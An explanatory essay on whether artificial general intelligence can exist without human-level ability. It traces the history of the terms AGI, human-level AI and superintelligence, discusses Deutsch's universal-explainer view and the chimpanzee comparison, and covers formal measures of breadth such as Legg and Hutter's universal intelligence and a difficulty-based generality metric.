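# General Intelligence and Human-Level Intelligence in AI: Whether One Can Exist Without the Other

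## What the question is and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can learn or perform a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Human-level AI usually means a system that performs about as well as people do. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, assuming that any system that fits one description will also fit the other.

Two imaginary machines pull the descriptions apart. One of them can do a thousand different kinds of task. It can read a map, add up a bill, retell a story, calm a quarrel over a toy and work out how an unfamiliar tap turns on, and it does each of these about as well as a seven-year-old child. The other machine plays chess better than anyone alive and does nothing else. Which of them is "general"? Most people would pick the childlike machine, even though only the chess player beats an adult at anything. If they are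 right, a system can be general without reaching the level of an adult human, and AGI and human-level AI are two ideas. If AGI includes adult performance by definition, the childlike machine is not AGI, however many things it can do. (A child is human too, so even this example depends on whose ability sets the level.)

The choice between these senses changes what a forecast of "AGI by 2030" predicts. It also changes which safety arguments apply, since a machine with a child's abilities in every field would be unlikely to outwit its makers. The meaning of company announcements depends on the same choice, including OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra, reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

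### Four terms and where they came from

The field's main terms combine two properties, generality and capability, in different ways. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and capability is how difficult those tasks can be.

| Term | Range of tasks | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task, or a few related ones | Any, including far above human |
| AGI | Very wide | The point in dispute |
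| Human-level AI | Some stated set | About as good as humans |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Far above human |

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel listed programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving and theorem-proving as examples of narrow AI, and granted that some were extremely successful. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made success part of the definition, describing narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" (quoted in the writer Jasmine Sun's timeline, *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*). A narrow system in Kurzweil's sense is already at or above the human level but lacks range.

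The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). The paper, which AI researchers did not notice, argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would make armed peace between rival states unstable. It used the phrase for machines that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle in place of people. The paper defined them as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. This definition covers both the breadth of a system's abilities and their strength.

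The term spread through a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on ambitious AI projects, provisionally called "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls thinking this title too controversial and emailing friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said the problem with "Real AI" was that narrow AI is also real AI, in its own sense. The collection appeared as Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), and Goertzel learned only afterwards that Gubrud had used the term earlier.

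Goertzel passed over the rival term "strong AI" partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given it another meaning, to do with whether a programmed computer really has a mind. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed a poor label for something like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which was a rather strong chess player. The editors preferred a word about breadth partly because narrow machines can be very strong.

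Their definition does not measure a program against humans. In the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel described AGI as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel's first chapter in a later volume on the theory of AGI, leaves out the worries and feelings. It describes a capacity that works in various environments, though not necessarily all possible ones, and that solves problems without necessarily being correct or optimal. The childlike machine would easily meet this description. The people who chose the term defined it by breadth, but their research programme also aimed at strength. Goertzel describes the subject of the 2006 book as AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond".

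The term "human-level AI" comes from a different line of thought, which judges machines against what people can do. In *agi (disambiguation)*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter jasmi.news, Sun counts the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson among those who preferred the term. In 2005, Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He argued that the way to pass was to build general-purpose systems that people could teach, instead of a separate program for each job. But the test measures only job performance, so ten thousand narrow programs, one per occupation, might score well without any of them being general. According to Wang and Goertzel, most AGI researchers doubt that such a collection would amount to general intelligence.

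Goertzel (2007) disliked the term "human level AI" for two reasons. It sets the goal too low, since humans may not be very intelligent compared with all possible minds, and "human level" is hard to define for an intelligence radically unlike ours.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. The version most people now quote, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both versions require breadth as well as strength, so they exclude the chess machine as too narrow and the childlike machine as too weak. Bostrom also excludes companies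 and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

### The g factor

Goertzel saw another advantage in the name AGI: it recalls the "g factor" of general intelligence, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. The resemblance is misleading. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as rotating shapes in the head or repeating back a string of digits, and g is a statistical summary of that tendency. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is their g multiplied by a weight for that test, plus a remainder specific to that person and test. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews a long dispute over whether g causes good performance. The correlations alone cannot settle it, because other causal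 arrangements would produce the same ones, and a modest reading treats g as just shorthand for the correlations. On either reading, g describes how people in a population differ, not how broad any one mind is. If everybody had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g to extract, though each mind would be as broad as before. A population of chess programs of varying quality could show a large g across openings, middlegames and endgames even if none of them could do anything but play chess.

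### How the meaning of AGI moved

By the 2020s many people were using "AGI" mainly to mean a high level of ability. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that the term's meaning has drifted and that people have lately come to combine generality with superhuman intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or else something like consciousness or a soul. Musser considers the level of intelligence independent of its generality. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were general despite being barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with those early models, because learning to predict text gave them abilities that nobody had directly trained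 them to have.

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, makes a similar point about ChatGPT. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, it was below human level in most ways, but it was clearly general in a way that AI systems before large language models were not. People adopted a new phrase, "general-purpose artificial intelligence", rather than calling it AGI, though on their face the two terms mean the same thing. This is fairly good evidence that the meaning of "AGI" had drifted, because people would not have needed a new term for breadth if "AGI" still meant that.

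The definitions in Sun's timeline change in the same way. The 2002 wording from Goertzel's circle describes solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones. OpenAI's 2018 Charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about tackling complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Sun's essay describes a gradual shift towards what people can measure, above all performance against humans on human jobs. It mentions that others have attributed this shift to AI companies turning from grand ambitions to selling products, or to their loosening the definition to fit the models they already had.

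This account is a little too simple, though. Gubrud's 1997 definition already described machines that rival or surpass the brain, so the strong sense is as old as the phrase. The evidence for a change is also testimony and selected quotations, some from people with a stake in what the term should mean, rather than a count of how writers used it each year. It is safer to say that both senses existed early on, that the people who popularised the term defined it by breadth, and that the strong sense has since become more common.

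### Four ways of not being human-level

Calling a general system "not human-level" can mean at least four things, and an argument that works for one meaning may not work for another.

A general system may be weaker than humans at every task, like the childlike machine. Such a system is a below-human general intelligence, and it is the hardest case for the view that breadth and human-level ability must occur together.

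A general intelligence may be stronger than humans throughout, as a superintelligence would be. Whether it then counts as "human-level" depends on whether the term means equal to humans or at least equal to them. Gubrud expected AI to bypass human equivalence altogether, because reproducing human intelligence would probably mean exceeding human capability. A computer that could reproduce human reasoning would also work without tiring, have direct access to fast calculation and stored facts, and be able to be copied without twenty years of schooling.

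A third possibility is an uneven, or "jagged", profile, in which a system is above humans on some tasks and below them on others. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick suggested that two leading models of that spring, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, were credibly a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough that someone with expertise had to find out where they could be relied on. Toner thinks the old vocabulary stopped working because of this unevenness. Had AI climbed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have satisfied all the competing definitions of AGI at about the same time. A jagged system may meet one definition years before it meets the next.

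Finally, a system may differ from humans in kind. It could equal people on every task and still lack emotions, consciousness or concern for right and wrong. Ability scores don't measure this difference, which can occur alongside any of the other three. The early definitions differed on this point. Gubrud wrote that advanced AGI need not be "conscious" or have any competence irrelevant to its job, while Pennachin and Goertzel included worries and feelings in their definition. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would have experiences.

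### Three questions inside "coherent"

People who ask whether the idea of general but not human-level intelligence is coherent may be asking whether it contradicts itself, whether anyone could build such a system, or whether one exists.

The definition of AGI determines whether an AGI below human level is a contradiction. Under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, an AGI that does worse than humans at most valuable work is a contradiction in terms. Under Wang and Goertzel's definition, it is not. The harder question is whether broad ability leads to strong ability even when the definition doesn't require it.

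A machine can be described without contradiction and still be impossible to build. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that work on AGI had acquired the reputation of work on perpetual motion. The idea of a machine that runs for ever without fuel is logically consistent, but the laws of physics rule it out. No known law rules out AGI, which they called "merely an engineering problem", if a very difficult one. Some kinds of general intelligence may nevertheless be possible to describe but impossible to build. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical specification of an ideally rational agent, precise enough for theorems about how well it performs, but, as Wang and Goertzel note, nobody can implement it directly. Engineers can only approximate it. Pennachin and Goertzel also imagined a system so good at the general side of intelligence that it would need no specialised parts.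 They left open whether it could be built in practice, and guessed that any AGI with resources as limited as ours would end up with specialisations, as we did.

A single existing example would answer all three questions, since anything that exists is possible and its description cannot contradict itself. The lack of an example would show much less, because such a system might be possible but not yet built. But recognising an example requires a settled definition. According to Toner, serious people declared that AGI had been achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

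## Whether a mind can be general and still weaker than a human one

Nobody has yet produced an example of a weak general mind that everyone accepts, so arguments that one could exist start from minds we already know, usually by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

### The argument from humans and chimpanzees

Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and the human brain is only about three times as large. The gap in what the two species can learn is far bigger than those figures suggest. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. A person can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it, although no human ancestor ever needed one. Many AI safety researchers use "general intelligence" as a name for whatever causes this gap, without committing themselves to a theory of how it works. Some of them go on to argue as follows:

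1. Humans can learn far more kinds of task than chimpanzees can, including many for which evolution never prepared them.
2. Humans are the only species we know of with this capacity, so we tend to identify it with our own overall level of ability.
3. Human minds also contain special skills that evolved for particular purposes, such as running, throwing stones and outwitting rivals, and general learning may not need them.
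4. So, for all we know, a mind could learn a very wide range of tasks and still be weaker overall than a human mind.

A mind that is general but weaker than a human one might learn everything slowly and still reach a modest standard in bookkeeping, sailing and German grammar. It might lack any talent for recognising faces or catching a ball. It need not resemble a person with a brain injury or a seven-year-old, since both have human brains.

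### How much the argument proves

Hardly anyone disputes that humans learn more kinds of task than chimpanzees do, but people disagree about why. One explanation is that tasks that look different require much of the same mental work. Steering a ship and forging a blade, for example, both require someone to break a plan into steps and correct their movements as they go. If the tasks had nothing in common, it would be an odd coincidence that one species of ape is better than all the others at nearly everything.

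The rival explanation is that humans are mainly better at passing on what they learn. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls reading that chimpanzees have at various times invented better tools, such as spears for hunting bush babies. The inventions spread by accident, without deliberate teaching, and then seem to die out. If this is the main difference between chimpanzees and humans, much of our breadth comes from culture, and a person who grew up alone would show little of it. Human achievements would then be weaker evidence for a single mental faculty, but they would still be some evidence, because a person who is taught bookkeeping must be able to learn it.

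The reliance on one species is a more serious weakness. Someone who has only seen one clock, in a church tower, cannot tell whether keeping time requires a tower. Similarly, the human example cannot show that breadth can exist without human-level strength, but it also gives no good grounds for assuming that the two always occur together. That is enough to defend a weak general mind as a coherent idea, but it falls well short of showing that anyone could build one.

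A person can learn more about a clock by opening it up, but nobody can yet properly examine general intelligence in this way. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing who views general intelligence very differently, similarly admits in Naval's interview *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it.

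Humans may not be the only general minds, if extinct species count. In Sana's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, from September 2025, Deutsch argues that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have had the same ability as we do, because their technology had too many parts that had to fit together and be used in the right way for genes alone to account for it. *Homo erectus* had a considerably smaller brain than ours, so it could be a natural case of a general mind on weaker hardware. But the evidence is indirect, and their tools improved extremely slowly over hundreds of thousands of years, as one would expect from either a weak general mind or one that was not general at all. Deutsch explains the slow progress differently, saying that they had the full ability but used it almost entirely to work out what other people were doing and why, so that they could copy it.

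Another idea is that general learning could work without our evolved special skills. In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch reasons that since humans have general intelligence and apes do not, the information for achieving it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A reply in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* points out a gap in this argument. Suppose intelligence needs four components, A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have all of them except D. Then D is the whole difference between us and them, but it would do nothing without the other three.

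The same objection applies to stripping a human mind down to its general part. Programmers probably think about code with brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing. Removing the skills that evolved for throwing stones might also remove some of the spatial reasoning that geometry relies on. So the claim that generality doesn't need the special skills is a guess, and it may be wrong for many of them. But the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on that claim, because a weaker mind could keep every component and have less of each.

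### Whether breadth needs a minimum of strength

A mind probably needs some minimum level of ability to be general, but it can be more general than another mind and still be worse at some tasks. The If Anyone Builds It website compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth is still the more general navigator because she can get to places she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town.

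But a map takes more memory than a route, so a mind with too little memory for a map would have to learn the way Alice does, however good its learning method was. Speed matters too, because an answer that arrives after the danger has passed is no use to an animal or a robot.

General intelligence may also require a minimum capacity for abstraction. Deutsch told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get out. A mind without that concept would do badly in any field where a plan can involve a temporary loss, such as chess or investment.

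Some plans also need several kinds of knowledge at once. A general AI playing Go might plan to phone its human opponent in the middle of the night so that the opponent plays badly the next day. It would need to know about people, sleep and telephones, and knowing about telephones alone would be useless for this purpose. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could not have made this plan because it could plan only within the rules of the game. A mind that gradually learns about more subjects might therefore gain very little ability for a while and then a great deal as it begins to combine what it knows.

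These arguments make it plausible that generality requires some minimum capacity, but they don't show that the minimum is the level of an adult human. Deutsch guesses that it is much lower, and that someone with sufficiently advanced technology could transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. An ape has far less memory than we do and lacks our specialised modules, but Deutsch argues that people don't fully use either. For example, most of what a person knows goes unused during a conversation. Deutsch thinks the experiment would be highly immoral, because it would deliberately create a person "inside deficient brain hardware". This is only a guess, since nobody knows how much memory a human mind needs, but the resulting person would be a general intelligence weaker than an ordinary human.

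### Whether "more general than a chimpanzee" is enough

The chimpanzee comparison sets a simple standard that may be too easy to meet. The If Anyone Builds It website treats generality as a matter of degree. IBM's Deep Blue could play only chess. With some variation, the algorithms behind AlphaGo could also play excellent chess and Atari video games, but they couldn't have gone out to buy milk. They were more general than Deep Blue, but hardly anyone would have called them AGI for that reason. A system slightly more general than a chimpanzee would have an equally weak claim to being called AGI.

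An absolute standard is no better, because some problems, such as recovering a long random password from its scrambled form, may be beyond any mind that fits inside the universe. "General" therefore has to be relative to something. People wanted the word in the first place because of the huge difference between chimpanzees and ourselves. A system that deserves the word should be near our side of that gap in the variety of things it can learn, even if it does all of them less well than we do.

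Goertzel's terms in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) allow for a system that is general but weaker than a human mind. A "human-capable AGI" is at least as good as people in every major aspect of intelligence, but plain AGI need not be. Goertzel doesn't think the lack of a sharp boundary between narrow and general AI is a great problem in practice. Biologists have no crisp definition of life either, and they still study viruses. Researchers disagree, though, about whether the change from narrow to general AI is gradual or a real break. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" is that building systems with broad scope and strong powers of generalisation is "qualitatively different" from building narrower ones, and Deutsch takes a much stronger position.

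### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch thinks the ability that matters is creating explanations, which are accounts of what exists in the world and of how and why it behaves as it does. In his view, people are "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle create an explanation of anything that has one, and any true AGI would be one too. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch predicted that AI would arrive "in a jump to universality", and that the programs just before the jump would be far weaker. Programs can gradually get better at imitating people, but Deutsch does not count that as progress towards thinking.

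In a conversation with Patel, Deutsch argued that humans and AGIs must have the same range. He reasoned that the brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can run any program that its speed and memory allow. People can overcome those limits with outside help, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

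Deutsch argues that special hardware would not give an alien or machine ideas that we could never grasp. He reasons that a special part of a brain is still connected to the rest by electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and give a person whatever ability that part provides. The only remaining possibility is that some truths are inexplicable to us however much hardware we add. Deutsch regards believing this as equivalent to believing in the supernatural, since anyone could say it about anything.

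In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch (2014) denied that apes which recognise themselves in a mirror have "any hint of the attributes of 'general intelligence'". He relied on the psychologist Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviours from one another but, in Deutsch's reading, never understand what the behaviours are for.

Patel was not convinced that the difference is so sharp, and gave the example of a cat that works out how to open a door. The cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. That looks like a guess followed by a test, which is how Deutsch thinks people create knowledge. Deutsch answered that genes can contain very sophisticated programs for dealing with new situations. A wolf's inherited program lets it chase a rabbit through a forest even though it has never met that exact arrangement of trees before.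 A program for jumping onto branches could also work for door handles.

This answer explains the cat's behavior, but it would also explain almost any other clever thing an animal did. Patel found it hard to imagine the ancestral situation in which cats acquired this knowledge. If inherited programs can be as flexible as Deutsch allows, we can't tell from watching an animal solve one new problem whether it has a little creativity or none.

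### Small computers and large ones

Deutsch's idea of a jump comes from computing. A universal computer can run any program, so it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. The standard mathematical version, the universal Turing machine, has unlimited memory. Given enough time, two universal machines can compute the same things even if one is far faster than the other.

In practice, people care about limits on time and memory. Suppose a machine performs *v* steps per second and has *M* units of memory, and a program needs *t* steps and *m* units. The machine will finish within *T* seconds only if *t* is no greater than *v* × *T* and *m* is no greater than *M*. Whether the machine is universal depends on which programs it could run given unlimited time and memory, so a universal machine can still be too slow, or have too little memory, to finish a particular program in time.

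A program can find the shortest round trip through a number of cities by checking every possible route. With 10 cities there are 181,440 routes, and with 20 there are about 60 million billion. The table shows how long the same program would take on a fast universal machine and on a slow one.

| Task | A billion routes per second | A thousand routes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cities | Under a thousandth of a second | About 3 minutes |
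| 20 cities | About 2 years | About 2 million years |

The slow machine is just as universal as the fast one, but it cannot practically do the larger task. More knowledge would help, because a well-known cleverer method solves the 20-city problem in roughly 400 million steps, or about five days at the slow machine's thousand steps per second. But that method must store some 20 million intermediate results, so a slow machine that was also short of memory would still be unable to solve the problem.

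Ordinary appliances show the same thing. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch observed that washing machines used to have custom circuits that could only run washing machines, until general-purpose chips became so cheap that it was easier for manufacturers to program one of those. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that it would be unwise to play video games on a washing machine's chip. Deutsch agreed that the parts that deal with the outside world have to be specialised, but said he had programmed his first video game on a Z80, a very modest early chip. Deutsch was talking about what the chip could compute in principle and Pinker about what it is good for, so they hardly disagreed.

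A general mind of low capability would be like that chip. If general intelligence is universality, no mind can be partly general, able in principle to understand chemistry but never history. The number of explanations a mind reaches in its lifetime still depends on its speed, its memory and what it already knows. Deutsch accepts this. "Children are universal", Deutsch said in the interview with Naval, though they know much less than adults do. So under Deutsch's theory, a machine with the abilities of a seven-year-old could be a universal explainer and still be weaker than an adult human mind.

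A slow universal explainer could in principle understand anything that Einstein could, if it had enough time, a better computer and the right education. Calling it "weaker" than a human would then describe only its circumstances, which its owners might quickly change by moving it to faster hardware.

Even in computing, there are several kinds of machine between those with a small fixed memory and universal ones. A machine with a single stack of notes, of which it can read only the top one, can check that brackets match in an expression of any length. No machine with a fixed memory can do that, but many computations are beyond the stack machine too. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch similarly conceded that minds could conceivably have other levels of universality below that of a universal explainer. He assumed only tentatively that there are none, knowing of no plausible argument that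 the different human abilities could arrive separately. If such levels exist, some minds could be partly general as well as weak.

### Objections to universality

One common reply to Deutsch is that nobody has built or found a truly universal machine. A universal Turing machine has unlimited memory, and no brain or computer does. On this view, there can be no jump to universality, because that would require a jump from finite to infinite memory. Nobody can completely reprogram a brain either, so people may have built-in ways of thinking that they can never escape.

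In the conversation Walker hosted, Deutsch answers that a real computer behaves exactly as a universal machine would until it reaches its limits, and that people can add memory as they need it by writing things down. This is a good answer for computation, but it works less well for understanding. With an endless notebook and enough patience, a person could follow the rules for computing some gigantic number without understanding what any of it meant. So being able to carry out any computation does not establish that a brain can grasp any explanation. Deutsch distinguishes the two, since a chess engine also runs on universal hardware and explains nothing. The claim that people can explain everything therefore needs separate evidence.

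Evidence on whether human minds are universal is hard to find. Defenders of universality point out that people seem able to understand whatever other animals do. If every mind were just a bundle of special skills, we might expect octopuses to do things that worked well for them but completely baffled us. But this may show only that we are cleverer than octopuses. If there are ideas no human can have, no human can offer one as a counterexample. Deutsch told Patel that the theory is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. Its support comes from the weakness of each particular claim that something is beyond us.

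Patel also asked Deutsch about differences between people. By Patel's figures, between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot do things such as total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that when so many people are affected, the cause must be what they have learned and wanted to learn, not their brains. He compared them to people who never learn Mandarin, who usually have nothing wrong with their brains. Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families are closely correlated, at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait might lead parents to treat such twins alike.

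An unidentified trait is a weak explanation for so strong a correlation, and Patel's view that brains differ in power is simpler. Adults who can't add up a deposit slip can still hold down a job, bring up children, follow the plot of a film and tell when a neighbour is lying, so their minds are very broad. If Patel is right, this example counts against the idea that everyone can reach every explanation, but it also provides a human case of breadth without great strength in academic tasks.

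Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, take a position between these two. They think humans do run a general algorithm, but under tight limits. The brain can do only so much computation, and the general part of the mind has restricted access to the rest, so people can't simply rewrite their instincts. If this is correct, the human level of intelligence is just set by our particular limits. An AI might become general while still weaker than humans, but there would be no reason for it to stay at that level as its developers gave it more training and computing power.

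These researchers worry that developers would not notice the weak stage, because a weak general component inside a system that ran mostly on learned habits might look like a very good narrow AI. Their critics reply that if generality can arrive below the human level, developers may have time to study it there. Some critics agree that universality is all-or-nothing but expect the abilities underneath it to grow smoothly, so that nothing dramatic would happen when a system became universal. The history of the washing machine fits the critics' view better, since replacing its custom circuit with a universal chip did not suddenly make it good at everything.

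### Recognising a weak general mind

If weak general minds are possible, there should be a way to tell when one has appeared. The best-known recent test would miss them, because passing it requires a major discovery in physics. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Sam Altman discussed how to recognise general intelligence with Deutsch at a public event on 24 September 2025. Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics, and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would show general intelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*.

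Finding a theory of quantum gravity would be strong evidence that an AI has general intelligence, but failing to find one would be very little evidence against it, because no human has found one yet either.

Deutsch's own criterion has less to do with difficulty. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* gives it as "How do we know that people are general intelligences? By telling their story". Deutsch holds that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, whereas a program that turns prompts into output has its problems chosen for it. A child who decides to find out where the puddles go has a story in this sense, so a weak mind could meet the criterion as easily as a strong one. The criterion is much harder to apply than an exam, because a language model can produce a fluent story about its motives whether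 or not the story is true. In the Sana episode, Deutsch said that the real sign of AGI would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with certain properties must have it, rather than anything in a machine.

Some researchers have looked for tests of behaviour instead of waiting for that theory. One suggestion is to train an AI on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it can make later discoveries. If the gap is short, the AI might succeed by combining published ideas that no single person had read together. That becomes much less likely if the gap is long, say from 1940 to 2020, but most people would fail too, and they are the clearest examples of general intelligence. A test that a weak general mind could pass would need easier problems in a much wider range of unfamiliar subjects, and would have to score range separately from difficulty.

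## Measuring breadth and ability separately

Scoring an agent's range separately from the difficulty of the tasks it can do requires defining each independently. The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence allows for general agents of any strength, from barely competent to ideal. But it gives each agent a single score that combines how many things the agent can do with how well it does them.

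### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) summarises what informal definitions of intelligence have in common as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the paper, an agent is anything that takes in observations and rewards and chooses actions, and the environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. Guessing one head every time works best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

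Universal intelligence is the agent's expected reward in every such environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including the odds of any chance events. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and no environment gives a total above 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The total, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

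The weighting favours agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects including this preference for simplicity in the definition of intelligence.

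This scale has no threshold at which an agent becomes general. Legg and Hutter describe "a general but simple agent" that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher than an agent that always acts at random, because nearly every environment has some regularity that the table can pick up. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, which does extremely well in one environment with a small weight and badly everywhere else. The score rises again if the agent can remember its last two steps, and again if it can plan two steps ahead, so that it will climb a playground slide for the ride down. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might rival us, since so much of the brain is specialised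 for our own senses.

So a general agent far below the human level is an ordinary case in this theory. But a broad, mediocre agent can have the same universal intelligence as a narrow, excellent one. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 2 bits and therefore weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter. An agent that collects half the available reward in each environment scores 0.5. So does an agent that collects all the reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two.

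Practical indexes have a similar problem. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and warns that narrow models may score low "despite being very capable within their domain". *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites this as an example of what happens when any index reduces a model's varied abilities to one number.

The weights don't reflect difficulty either. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that has very complicated rules but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It has a low weight because it is complex, but an agent could succeed in it by doing nothing.

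Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *K* also depends on the "reference machine", in effect the programming language that the descriptions use. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed that the measure is biased unless that choice is restricted.

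Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then proved that a bad choice of reference machine can completely overturn the ranking. With a suitable machine, any policy that a computer can follow scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI can score close to the minimum. One way to do this is to give most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops all reward once the agent departs from a chosen routine. Such machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter knew of no natural choice that would exclude them.

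*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) extended Legg and Hutter's work with a separate "degree of generality" to distinguish general from narrow AI. A later group developed a way to separate breadth from ability using ordinary test results.

### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, organised tasks by difficulty instead of complexity. They consider an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one.

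Suppose an examiner lines up tasks of every kind by difficulty, *h*, starting with the trivial ones, and records the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level, *p*(*h*). Plotting *p* against *h* gives a curve that usually starts high and falls. Capability is the area under the curve:

*C* = ∫ *p*(*h*) d*h*

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder has a capability of 3. Other agents can have the same capability with their successes scattered along the scale. To measure the scatter, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the curve's first moment, which multiplies the success rate at each level by the difficulty and adds up the results:

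*M* = ∫ *h* × *p*(*h*) d*h*

Exchanging a success on an easy task for one on a hard task leaves the area unchanged but increases the moment. The smallest moment for a given capability therefore belongs to an agent that solves everything up to difficulty *C* and nothing beyond it. The moment of this "step" is the integral of *h* from 0 to *C*, which is *C*²/2. So 2*M* − *C*² is zero for a clean step and positive for every other curve. Its square root is the spread, in the same units as difficulty:

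*S* = √(2*M* − *C*²)

Generality is 1/*S*, which becomes infinite for a clean step. If success falls off along a normal curve, the spread *S* equals that curve's standard deviation.

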